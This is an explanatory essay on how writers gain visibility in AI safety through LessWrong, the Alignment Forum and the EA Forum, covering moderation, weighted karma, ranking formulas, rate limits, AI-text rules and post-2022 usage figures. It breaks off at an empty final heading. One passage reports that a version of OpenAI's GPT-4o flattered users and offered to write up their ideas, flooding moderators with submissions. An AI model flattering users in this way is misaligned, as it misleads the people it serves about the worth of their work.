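# How visibility in AI safety is earned on forums, X, Substack, arXiv, laboratory blogs and podcasts

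## How people became known in AI safety before 2022

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Its technical core is alignment research, which *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) loosely defines as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans. Until about 2022, a large part of the field's public argument took place on three websites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (usually "the EA Forum"). Readers' votes on posts and comments largely determine what others see on these sites. Someone with no job at a university or an AI company could become known to established researchers by writing there and drawing their criticism.

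Since then, attention has gone to X, Substack newsletters, podcasts, AI companies' research blogs and arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. People in the field disagree about whether this attention shifted away from the forums or added to what they already had.

### The three forums

LessWrong, the oldest of the forums, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about forming truer beliefs that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to the new community site in 2009, according to the LessWrong team's *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The site's stated subject was human rationality, but Yudkowsky's interest in teaching it came from AI safety. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had tried to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning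 skills he thought the work required, partly to find and train new researchers.

LessWrong nearly failed before Oliver Habryka took over in 2017. In a later funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations, he wrote that by 2016 activity had dropped to about a quarter of its 2015 peak, which he put down to old software and a lack of dedicated moderators. He rewrote the software, relaunched the site in late 2017 and hired a full-time team. That team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum's wiki, and still runs the site.

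The same people built the Alignment Forum for technical work. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the beta version launched on 10 July 2018 and the official version on 29 October 2018, and a predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, dates from around 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, timed a new series introducing its research to coincide with the official launch (MIRI, 2018). The Alignment Forum shares a database with LessWrong. Everything on the Alignment Forum is automatically cross-posted (published in two or more channels) to LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong posts appear on the Alignment Forum.

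The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and that counts AI risk among its main causes. According to the forum's own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog and got a new codebase and a dedicated team in 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports it. The two sites look and behave very similarly because the forum runs on the software that Habryka's team wrote for LessWrong.

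### Why a small field published on forums

When the Alignment Forum opened, its founders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, an explainer from August 2021, the LessWrong team called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on which questions matter or what would count as an answer. A journal would have had few referees, and they would have disagreed about how to judge a paper.

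The team's case for a forum was roughly that a well-designed website publishes work immediately, gives each piece a link that anyone can share, and lets many readers rate it. They called this distributed rating a form of "peer review" (the quotation marks are theirs). In an earlier age, they said, they might have put their effort into journals or conferences instead.

Comments on the forums were much easier to compare to peer review than votes were. A referee has to read the whole paper and give reasons, and an editor can insist on changes, while a voter didn't have to explain the vote and may not have finished the post. The comment section took the place of referees' reports. Criticism there was public, arrived quickly, and often came from the few people best placed to give it.

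Forums also gave newcomers a way in. According to the 2021 explainer, a newcomer could post alignment work on LessWrong and join the discussions there without a supervisor. Members of the Alignment Forum could promote posts they liked to the Alignment Forum. If this kept happening, the administrators might offer the newcomer membership, though usually only after several members had become excited about the person's work.

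Evan Hubinger has said that Alex Zhu's LessWrong explainer of Paul Christiano's research agenda was a major factor in his coming to work on that agenda. Hubinger went on to write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a forum series with an accompanying paper. Rohin Shah, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, credits it with bringing far more prominence to "inner alignment", the problem of a trained system acquiring goals its developers did not intend. Hubinger now leads a team at Anthropic. Habryka chose these testimonials for donors, so they are evidence that this route existed, but not of how many people took it.

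In the same appeal he went further, claiming that the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI, especially before 2022, took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He ran both sites and was asking for money to keep running them. His claim also covers only public thinking, and a good deal of thinking went on in offices, at retreats and in private documents.

Forums attracted newcomers because they were fast, but Kirchner and colleagues observed that when researchers spread ideas across many media to exchange them faster, the field becomes opaque from outside and hard for young people to enter. For example, a reader who arrived late in 2021 commented under that year's explainer that they had taken its reading list literally and started with the top item, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The reader found it a confusing introduction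 to the field.

### Gatekeeping and its three parts

Gatekeeping means control over whose work reaches an audience. It has three parts, and the book trade has a familiar example of each.

- **Admission** is deciding who may publish in a channel at all. A publisher accepts one manuscript and returns another.
- **Ranking** is deciding which published items people meet first. A bookseller puts some titles on the table by the door and shelves the rest upstairs.
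- **Certification** is giving an item a mark that readers take as a sign of quality. A jury awards a prize, and the publisher prints a gold sticker on the cover.

The Alignment Forum had strict admission rules. In 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post without review. Anyone else's submission went into a queue, and reviewers were supposed to decide within three days and explain any refusal in at least one sentence. Working on alignment professionally, even very well, was not enough for membership. LessWrong was far more open, and submissions to the Alignment Forum appeared there immediately, whatever the reviewers later decided.

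The forums based their rankings on karma, the sum of the votes on a post or comment, with more weight given to voters who had earned a lot of karma themselves. Readers took a high score as a recommendation. They also took promotion from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum as a sign that a member or administrator thought the piece belonged among the specialists' work. In 2019 the LessWrong team added an annual review to pick out the best writing on both sites.

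An Alignment Forum member could publish there without review, vote, and promote other people's work. The LessWrong team gave the extent of these powers as a reason for keeping the bar to membership high. An independent board, with representatives of the major alignment research organisations, oversaw the big decisions. A post that the Alignment Forum turned down might still do well on LessWrong. Readers' votes mattered a great deal, but a small group of established people decided who got into the Alignment Forum, the most specialised venue.

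### The 2022 baseline

The best count of the resulting posts and papers comes from Kirchner and colleagues, and it describes the field in the spring of 2022. On 21 March of that year, they downloaded forum posts through GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forums. They also collected alignment papers from arXiv.

| Channel | Items collected by Kirchner and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LessWrong | about 28,250 posts |
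| Alignment Forum | 2,138 posts |
| arXiv | 707 papers |

"Researching Alignment Research: Unsupervised Analysis" found that the field was growing quickly, from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Its count of Alignment Forum posts is consistent with the LessWrong team's figure of roughly two thousand in August 2021.

The arXiv data at first seemed to show a decline after 2019, which surprised the researchers until they traced it to papers their collection had missed. Their forum summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, calls the decline spurious and reports that they corrected the published dataset. Papers are easy to miss because arXiv has no category for alignment, so someone has to decide paper by paper what belongs, whereas Alignment Forum posts are all in one place under one label. A similar difficulty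 arose with posts in a later project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, whose author built a database of papers and then used a successor of the Kirchner dataset to add posts from the forums and blogs.

By early 2022, the Alignment Forum probably carried a substantial part of the alignment literature, alongside a smaller but real body of papers. The forum had three posts for every arXiv paper counted, but that ratio overstates its share, because a post might take an afternoon while a paper might take a year, and the arXiv count had known gaps. LessWrong's much larger total is not a measure of the field either, because the site covers many subjects besides AI.

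Kirchner and colleagues also found that output was very unequal. Most researchers had written little, but six had more than 60 articles each across the Alignment Forum and arXiv. The field was small, so people who wrote that much were hard to overlook.

### Early complaints

Many of the researchers the Alignment Forum was meant for posted little or nothing there. In a LessWrong thread from around 2019, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, the writer reported that the vast majority of alignment researchers at a recent research retreat either did not post or comment on the two sites or did so much less than the writer would have liked. The writer had not had a chance to ask them why, but guessed that they were put off by harsh criticism, slow replies, the feeling of losing an argument because the other side had more upvotes, and the prospect of their mistakes staying on the record. The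 writer thought this was hard to fix because people differ in how much unpleasantness they can take, so enough of it to discourage thick-skinned bad writers will also drive away some thin-skinned good ones.

The replies are better evidence because people gave their own reasons in them. Shah's reason was that most of the audience shared a set of assumptions he did not hold. He called this set "viewpoint X" and said it combined a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions (mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants) with a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors. Apart from newsletters and a retrospective, he classed all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum as coming from this viewpoint.

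He thought the votes showed the same lean. He had written the first two chapters of his series on value learning to win such readers over to his actual view, which he gave in the third, but the third got fewer upvotes. Readers drop out of any long series, which could explain the third chapter's votes, but not why the first chapter's posts on misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective) had also done worse than the posts around them.

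When the LessWrong team asked 34 early users of the Alignment Forum what they would like to read, theoretical work of the kind MIRI did averaged 4.4 out of 5, and machine-learning work of the kind OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams did averaged 4.2. If those answers were sincere, the shortage of machine-learning work on the forum had more to do with who wrote there than with what readers wanted. Shah's account suggests that the shortage may have sustained itself, since what put him off most was the lack of people close to his own view.

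Another commenter objected to karma itself. He said it influenced his motivations and research taste, and he did not want to drift toward what the average LessWrong reader liked. He also disliked the Alignment Forum's badges and separate karma because he thought they divided users into approved experts and everyone else. He thought the member list represented viewpoint X better than the field.

Public discussion was also inefficient. Shah estimated that he and another researcher reached an understanding about five times faster after moving one dispute from the comments to private messages. He admitted that the chat would have been useless to a newcomer, and that he might not follow it himself two months later. Others in the thread defended public writing because it reaches more people, leaves a searchable archive, and makes it harder for an opponent to keep changing the subject. A commenter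 who worked mostly alone wanted more discussion on the site and was not surprised that people with retreats to go to posted less. That seems right, and it suggests that the forums most helped people who had no other way of being heard. However, the thread includes complaints only from people who were still on the site, not from those who had left.

People also worried about losing writers to other platforms before LessWrong's relaunch, though the site later recovered. In the discussion *LessWrong Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star*, regulars described how much of the conversation had moved to Tumblr, Twitter and Facebook, and one reader complained of having no time to track it all and feeling left behind.

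### November 2022

The way people became known in AI safety began to change after two events in November 2022. On 11 November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and best-known figures. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and within weeks millions of people who had never heard of LessWrong had a reason to care about what AI might do.

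## How forum voting decides what is seen

When a newcomer submitted a post about AI risk to LessWrong in the months after ChatGPT's release, a moderator read it first and could reject it. If the moderator approved it, readers voted on it, and the site's software used those votes and the post's age to rank it on the front page. The moderators also picked a few posts each week to send out by email. The EA Forum works in much the same way.

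### Getting past the moderators

LessWrong's moderators check new users when they first post or comment, and reject what they think is a poor fit for the site. Rejected pieces stay visible in a separate section, so readers can judge the decision for themselves. Most users who are approved can then publish without prior review.

LessWrong sets a higher bar for newcomers who want to write about AI. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, written by a moderator, attributes this to AI's rising profile, which was bringing in many more people, and to the team's fear of losing what made the site's discussions good. The moderators were reviewing about 20 posts and comments a day from fairly new users. In that moderator's experience, the ones that readers downvoted were mostly badly argued, hard to read or rude, or repeated old points without adding anything.

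Regular readers have seen the question "why not just unplug it?" many times and don't want to see it again. But the site's core readings are more than half a million words long, and a machine-learning researcher with a decent objection may not know that the regulars have a stock answer to it.

The EA Forum also checks new users. According to *Forum update* (2020), it hid their posts completely until a moderator had reviewed the user. In *New?*, a guide for newcomers, the forum's moderators suggest starting with an introduction in the welcome thread rather than a post. They say that they often move first posts to "personal blog", which the front page doesn't show by default.

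LessWrong's moderators sort each new post into Frontpage or Personal. A Frontpage post has to be timeless, relevant to the site's main interests, and written to explain rather than persuade. Taken literally, these rules would keep much AI safety writing off the front page, such as a reaction to a current bill or an appeal to sign an open letter. A Personal post is still public, but to find one, readers have to change a setting, visit the author's profile or notice it in the feed of recent comments.

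### Text written with AI

In 2025 LessWrong asked people who used AI for writing help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators said they enforced the style rule, which was close to a ban, fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

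*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced the earlier policy on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in 2026. Authors must now put "LLM output" into a visibly different block that names the model. The term covers text that an LLM wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code, or facts and arguments that the author found with an LLM's help but put in their own words.

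The moderators explained that readers treat a post as testimony, so "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer when someone asks an author why they are so sure of a claim. The site now automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold on its AI-text detector, whether the author is new or established, and the moderators said they were lowering that threshold. They also warned newcomers that a post consisting mostly of labelled AI text would probably be rejected.

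Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected to the rules. He said he often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up in his own style, and then edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI writing, and said he would instead have broken the policy or published on a personal blog and perhaps linked to it. The moderators replied that the four posts he listed were fine, and one reported that all four had scored 0.0 on the detector. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood behind a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that high-karma users also got it wrong, though less often than new ones.

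The written rule is stricter than the one the moderators apply, which depends on the detector and on whether a text seems AI-written to them. They offered to look at doubtful cases before publication, but newcomers are less likely than established authors to know about this offer and more likely to learn of the rule from a rejection.

### What a vote is worth

Any registered user can vote on a post. Clicking the button casts a normal vote, and holding it down casts a strong vote, whose weight rises with the voter's karma. The weights below are from jimrandomh and others on LessWrong, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* has an identical table.

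| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If thirty newcomers each give a post a normal upvote, it gains 30 points. Three users with 25,000 karma each can cancel that with strong downvotes, which are worth 10 points apiece. The post is then back at zero, although ten times as many people voted for it as against it. The newcomers can't fix this by casting strong upvotes instead, because a strong vote from someone with no karma is also worth 1 point.

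The weight of a user's strong vote, cast by holding the button down, rises mostly early. It goes from 1 point to 6 with the first 1,000 karma, and takes another 24,000 to reach 10. Normal votes hardly vary, so a veteran's vote counts only twice as much as a newcomer's unless the veteran casts a strong vote.

A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalls that each vote on the EA Forum counted for one karma until the forum relaunched in late 2018, and that as far as they knew, nobody re-weighted the old votes. A score of 40 from 2016 therefore probably took more voters than a score of 40 today.

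Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, which LessWrong was still calling an experiment in July 2022. It lets a reader mark a comment as wrong but worth having. Agreement votes don't count towards karma or affect what the site shows first.

### From karma to the front page

LessWrong's documentation gives the formula for its list of latest posts as the one used by Hacker News, a technology news site where readers also vote on links. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that formula with its numbers:

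$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{votes}-1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours}+2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

On LessWrong, karma replaces the vote count in the formula. The calculations below use Hacker News's constants as of 2013. LessWrong may have set its own, so the calculations show how such a formula behaves but can't predict LessWrong's front page to the hour.

Age has the larger exponent, so every post sinks eventually. Ignoring the small added constants, a post needs nearly five times the karma to keep the same score each time its age doubles, because karma has to grow as the 2.25th power of age (1.8 divided by 0.8). A post with 10 points after four hours scores about 0.23, and a day-old post needs about 245 points to match it.

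Early votes matter a lot under this formula. If a two-hour-old post has 5 points, one strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma lifts it to 15 and multiplies its score by about 2.7. Without further votes, the score would take another three hours to fall back to its earlier level. During those hours more people see the post, and some of them vote. A downvote of the same size would take the post below zero, where few people would see it.

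The timing of the moderators' Frontpage decision can matter for the same reason, since a post that spends its first day as a Personal post is out of sight when it could get the most attention. One person who regularly posts lists of AI safety resources talked of losing about half the karma on several posts that were moved to the front page only after they asked.

LessWrong's team has adjusted the basic formula to boost posts about rationality and about how the world works, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* (2024). The team added these boosts when AI content seemed about to crowd out everything else. Users can change them, but under the default settings an AI post needs more karma than a rationality post of the same age to rank equally.

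After a change described in the same announcement, half of a logged-in reader's front page still came from the karma-and-age list, and the other half came from a commercial recommendation engine based on what that reader had clicked on, read to the end and voted on. The team complained that the old list showed only recent posts and so pushed discussion towards the latest topic, when they wanted the site to be timeless.

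In the first tests, the engine raised the click rate by 20 to 30 percent, but the developers noticed that it did this by recommending the most clickbait-like titles. They made it draw half of its picks from posts more than a year old, 30 percent from posts between 30 days and a year old, and 20 percent from the last month. Clicks fell, but they kept the change. Votes did little to solve the problem, because readers voted for clickbait at least as readily as for other posts.

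The EA Forum also sorts its front page by karma and age. In *Follow and Filter Topics*, the forum's staff explain that following a topic adds the equivalent of 25 karma to posts about it, and that readers can reduce a topic or hide it.

### Selection by editors

LessWrong's moderators also curate about three Frontpage posts a week. Each gets a star, a place at the top of the homepage and an email to more than 30,000 subscribers (as of January 2025). Typically, over half of the subscribers open the email. The EA Forum's staff send a digest of the previous week's best posts every Wednesday.

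Curation may help a little-known author more than a few dozen points of karma would, because it reaches people who didn't visit the site that week and its effect lasts longer than two days. A handful of staff, rather than the voters, award this mark, which is the most valuable one an individual post can get in its first weeks.

### What karma rewards

In *Forum karma overrates some posts*, Lizka and Ben, two of the EA Forum's staff, reported that all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community, even though community posts received less than a third of the forum's total karma that year.

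Lizka and Ben attributed the high karma of community posts to how many people feel able to vote on them. A forecasting post interests forecasters, and an animal welfare post interests people who work on animals, but nearly everyone on the forum has an opinion about the forum. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people vote on usually ends up with more karma, even if no individual reader valued it much. A post about the site's font could easily get more karma than one about a flaw in clinical trials. High-karma posts then stay on the front page longer and collect still more votes. Authors notice what gets rewarded, and Lizka and Ben worried that some would gradually drift towards community topics without quite meaning to.

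Several readers disagreed. One thought high karma was useful because it marked posts that a general reader would get something out of, and said karma missed many good niche posts but rarely promoted bad ones. Another asked who the staff were to decide which posts were more important. A third pointed out that development economists and pandemic specialists mostly work elsewhere, and that detailed discussion of their subjects is probably better held where they can join in.

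The second of these is the weakest, because Lizka and Ben's argument doesn't depend on the staff's ranking of topics. If ten groups of specialists each care deeply about a different post, and all of them care slightly about an eleventh, adding up votes puts the eleventh on top. Adding up votes also hides disagreement because, as another commenter noted, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and none against.

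Few voters can check a proof, so an AI safety post's karma is probably a better guide to whether the post was readable and widely relevant than to whether its technical result is correct.

The EA Forum responded by ranking posts on the community topic lower. It had already been subtracting 25 karma from these posts when ranking them, but scores had risen over the years, so the deduction had little effect. The staff switched to a percentage, deducting 25 percent for existing users who hadn't changed their settings and 50 percent for logged-out visitors and accounts created after 9 June 2022. The posts kept their karma, so authors still had the same incentive to write them.

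### Rate limits

Since 2023, votes on LessWrong have also affected how often a person may write. The main measure is "recent karma", the net karma of a user's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out the user's own votes for them. These are the main thresholds in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* as of January 2025:

| Trigger | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
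| Total karma −1 or lower | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower (users with under 2,000 karma) | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1, 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5, 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15, 4 downvoters, total karma 500 or lower | 1 comment every three days |
| Last month's karma −30, 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or lower | 1 comment a week |
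| Recent karma −15, 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma −30, −45 or −60, 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or lower | 1 post every two, three or four weeks |

A single post that reaches −15 with 4 downvoters can also limit its author to one post a week. An edit to the announcement restricts the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, but several of the thresholds listed below the edit don't include that condition. The moderator who designed the limits admitted in the announcement that the explanation was poor.

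The minimum number of downvoters was meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, but it doesn't work very well because people who write a lot pick up a few downvoters even when readers like most of what they say. For example, a user's last 20 comments might add up to +6, with four different downvoters among them. If an opponent with 10,000 karma, who may be one of the four, strong-downvotes two of the user's replies at 9 points each, the user's recent karma drops to −12, and the listed thresholds limit them to one comment a day.

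The designer accepted this point in the comments, saying that one strong downvote was likely to trigger the limit for such a person because enough users had already downvoted them. This was after a user called Bhauth, who had been caught by the limits, posted sarcastic advice on avoiding them. Bhauth told users to strong-downvote foolish replies instead of answering them, and to avoid saying true things that most readers don't already know. Anyone the limit did catch should write comments too dull for anyone to vote on, so that the unpopular ones would drop out of the last 20. Bhauth's complaint was popular enough to lift the limit.

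Another user had waited seven days to comment and believed one person's downvotes had caused the wait. A moderator checked and said none of the user's previous few comments had been downvoted by only one person, but agreed that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed quite bad. He also thought the limits affected very few people. That may well be right, but counting the people who hit a limit leaves out those who stayed quiet to avoid one.

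The EA Forum's moderators adopted the same limits in August 2025, replacing a couple of their own. They mentioned a growing number of new users who posted a lot of low-quality AI-generated text. One commenter replied that a minority of voters shouldn't be able to restrict someone most voters had upvoted, and proposed requiring about two-thirds of the votes to be negative. He also wanted a quick appeal to a human moderator, and manual review before any limit on a user with a fair amount of karma. He thought such users were unlikely to start posting AI filler and more likely to have been downvoted for an unpopular view. The team said it would consider this once it had data on how the limits worked.

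Authors on LessWrong can also shut out critics without a vote once they have 2,000 karma. They can then delete comments on their own Frontpage posts and ban people from commenting on any of their posts.

### The Alignment Forum's bar

Nobody can get into the Alignment Forum through votes. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) describes the forum's close tie to LessWrong as a way of giving established researchers room for specialist discussion while letting newcomers take part and prove themselves. Members' votes also appear on LessWrong as a separate score marked with an omega, so readers can see what the specialists thought of a post as well as what everyone else did.

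According to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum's members were researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, and their collaborators, and the group would not grow quickly. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a member of the forum's team said that, besides promotion from LessWrong, people could get in by doing alignment work good enough for him to recognise their name, or by attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members. Both routes are much easier for someone who already has connections in the field.

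*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* was written after its author had applied for membership three times. He could reach the team only through a personal contact, and he learned how promotion worked about six months after his first application. He wanted the team to publish its standards, perhaps with acceptance rates or examples of successful track records, and to avoid looking like an old boys' club, but he didn't insist on a lower bar.

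The team replied that an application was only information to consider when deciding whom to invite. It almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that it thought good, and it defended this on the grounds that members could promote other people's work.

This is a fair defence of a high bar for that power, but it doesn't explain well why a competent researcher should have to go through a review queue just to post, since the site could have separated posting from that power. Other critics said the bar was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum, and one of them was frustrated that decent AI posts got lost there among everything else. At one point a team member talked about renaming the Alignment Forum, starting a broader one beside it, or closing it and letting other people fill the gap.

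### The dispute over weighted votes

Critics of weighted voting mostly object that it gives the most power to people who already fit in. One EA Forum user, on learning that some people's votes could count 16 times as much as a newcomer's, complained that this encouraged groupthink. The forum's highest-karma users had a weight of only 9 at the time, but the objection applies at either weight. Users earn karma by pleasing existing voters, and then have more say in what gets upvoted next. A well-known blogger can also earn karma without years of taking part in discussions, by publishing posts that already had an audience elsewhere.

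A separate problem with strong votes is that people choose for themselves how often to use them. A user with 100 karma who casts a strong vote every time, by holding the button down, gives 3 points per vote, while a user with 20,000 karma who saves strong votes for special occasions usually gives 2. One woman who wanted the EA Forum to abolish strong votes compared the system to a party where some guests talk more forcefully than others. She had noticed that she expressed her opinions more tentatively than many of her male friends did, even when she was just as sure of them.

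LessWrong argues that people who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more voting influence than people who have just signed up. On the EA Forum, one defender of weighted votes said they helped make moderation sustainable, because experienced users push bad posts out of sight before a moderator needs to act. The defender usually agreed with the result when a post's score fell below zero. Another user saw the weights as a modest barrier that kept the site's culture from drifting towards that of the rest of the internet when many new people arrived at once.

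A critic offered a decent rebuttal to the argument from cost, pointing out that Reddit's forum for Excel users was about three times as active as the EA Forum and that volunteers moderated it without weighted voting. Another participant replied that an Excel forum never has to get through something like the collapse of FTX. That is true, but a crisis is also when people are most tempted to use strong votes in anger. A third participant asked what seems to me the most important question here, whether there was any evidence that heavily weighted votes hid the right posts more often than lightly weighted ones would.

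LessWrong's moderators deny that the system punishes dissent as such. The moderator who designed the rate limits conceded that voters were harder on weak contrarian posts than on weak posts they agreed with, but he thought they rewarded good criticism heavily. He cited Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's old name), which was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site, and Paul Christiano's list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Both men were already well known to LessWrong's readers, so their success doesn't show how an unknown critic would do with the same arguments.

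Someone could settle part of this by recounting a few years of votes with equal weight to see which posts would have stayed on the front page. Only the sites' administrators could do this, because individual votes are private, and nobody in these threads produced such a count.

Some LessWrong users have proposed counting votes the way X counts ratings when it decides which reader-written corrections to show under a post. X favors corrections that people who usually disagree with each other both rate as helpful, so support from one camp is not enough. On LessWrong, a post that both Yudkowsky's admirers and his critics liked would rank above one that only his admirers liked. A member of the LessWrong team said he was interested in such features.

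## What usage figures show about the forums since 2022

Published usage figures do not fit well with the common account that people in AI safety have left the forums for X, Substack and podcasts since 2022. LessWrong drew more visitors in 2025 than in 2024, and its team calls 2025 the site's biggest year so far. The EA Forum lost about a third of its monthly users in the two years after FTX collapsed, then held roughly level through 2025.

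Nearly all of these numbers come from the organisations that run the sites, which published several of them while asking for donations or job applications. LessWrong's headline numbers include anyone who opens a page, while the EA Forum's yearly numbers cover people who log in, so it's safer to compare each site with its own past than with the other.

### LessWrong's spike, dip and record year

By late 2024, activity on LessWrong was four to five times its 2017 level on almost every measure, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Many of the measures had peaked in 2023 and then dropped. Habryka, who wrote the appeal, attributed the spike largely to ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" (an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone), and an article by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine. He thought the FTX collapse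 had probably reduced LessWrong's traffic, though much less than the EA Forum's.

ChatGPT and the TIME article both came from outside LessWrong, so in 2023 attention to AI elsewhere brought people to the forum. One would expect the opposite if the forum and the wider world were competing for the same readers.

In his next appeal, in December 2025, Habryka reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 percent more sessions (visits to the site) and page views. These numbers came from Google Analytics, and he warned in a footnote that AI agents, programs that browse the web on someone's behalf, had made it much less reliable. He guessed that it overstated the increase by a factor of about two. If so, LessWrong had a little under 50 percent more users than the year before, and about a third more sessions and page views.

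Habryka's rounded totals suggest that even this may be generous. He had earlier put LessWrong's traffic at around 3 million users and 20 million page views a year, and for 2025 he gave 4.2 million users and 22 million views. Users rose by 40 percent but views by only 10 percent. These percentages are approximate, because the earlier totals were rough inputs to an estimate of advertising income and the 2025 totals leave out the last weeks of the year. But views per user fell from about 6.7 to about 5.2, which could mean that many of the new visitors were bots or people who opened a page or two and never came back.

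The growth in views looks real, but it is less certain that they reached a record high. A rise of a third in 2025 would have taken them past the 2023 peak only if the 2024 figure was less than a quarter below that peak.

An outside estimate from the web traffic company Similarweb (2026) ranked LessWrong 38,129th among the world's websites in January 2026, with about three pages and just under four minutes per visit. A single month's estimate can't establish a trend. Lightcone published its last two sets of yearly numbers in its winter appeals, so it probably won't publish its 2026 numbers before the end of the year.

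### Three times as many submissions

Habryka said that the amount of new writing sent to LessWrong had also more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Rejections jumped in March, which he blamed on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model that flattered its users. A chatbot that tells people their ideas are brilliant and offers to write them up can lead to many more submissions for moderators to review.

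Lightcone rebuilt its moderation tools in response and cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40 percent. If that saving applied to each submission, moderators would still need about 80 percent more time to process three times as many. The tripling mostly reflects how much easier it has become to produce a post, and does not mean that three times as many people want to take part in the discussion.

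Counts of published posts are a better guide, but a single event can inflate them. LessWrong had 748 posts in November 2025, and 212 of them came from Inkhaven, a residency at which 41 writers paid to spend the month at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley and publish daily. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places that month. Without Inkhaven there would have been 536 posts, or somewhat more if a few residents had posted anyway.

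Inkhaven shows that writers can still win over LessWrong's voters in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that writers choose to post there unprompted, because the site's owners ran the programme. Forty-one people writing daily for thirty days would produce about 1,230 pieces, so only about one in six ended up on LessWrong. The rest presumably went on the writers' own blogs.

One reader said that most of the interesting discussion on LessWrong in September was in quick takes, the short informal posts that the site lists separately. The same reader said that Inkhaven brought the discussion back to full posts. If so, the number of full posts can rise or fall while the amount of discussion stays about the same.

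### The EA Forum after FTX

The EA Forum had 5,509 monthly users in November 2022 and 3,561 in November 2024, a fall of 35 percent. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the forum, used to publish the monthly numbers on a public dashboard. According to comments on CEA's February 2026 growth report, the dashboard stops at February 2025, and staff had prioritized other projects over maintaining it.

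November 2022 is a poor baseline because FTX collapsed that month and people came to the forum to read and argue about it. Sarah Cheng, who ran the forum from 2024 until she left for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, has said that drama is the biggest driver of engagement there and also produces the worst comment sections. Some of the 35 percent fall is therefore due to the scandal dying down, but probably not all of it. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), Cheng reported that usage had fallen steadily since early 2023, and interest in FTX seems unlikely to have taken two years to fade.

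Applications to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, fell even further, by 42 percent, from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024. The forum user who compared the two declines attributed both to a change in the wider mood, not to anything the forum's staff had done. This seems right to me as far as it goes, because someone who had switched from reading the EA Forum to reading Substack would have had no reason to stop applying to conferences.

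Other users pointed out that CEA and similar organisations had cut back their outreach after FTX collapsed, so fewer new people were hearing about effective altruism. They also cited reduced funding and disillusionment with the movement's ideas, organisations or leaders. Funding probably matters less for the forum than for conferences, since the forum is free to use and almost always had one person working on content.

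The decline stopped in mid-October 2024, according to a commenter who tracked daily hours of engagement and put the total at around 240 hours a day over the following months.

### Fewer staff and the same number of users

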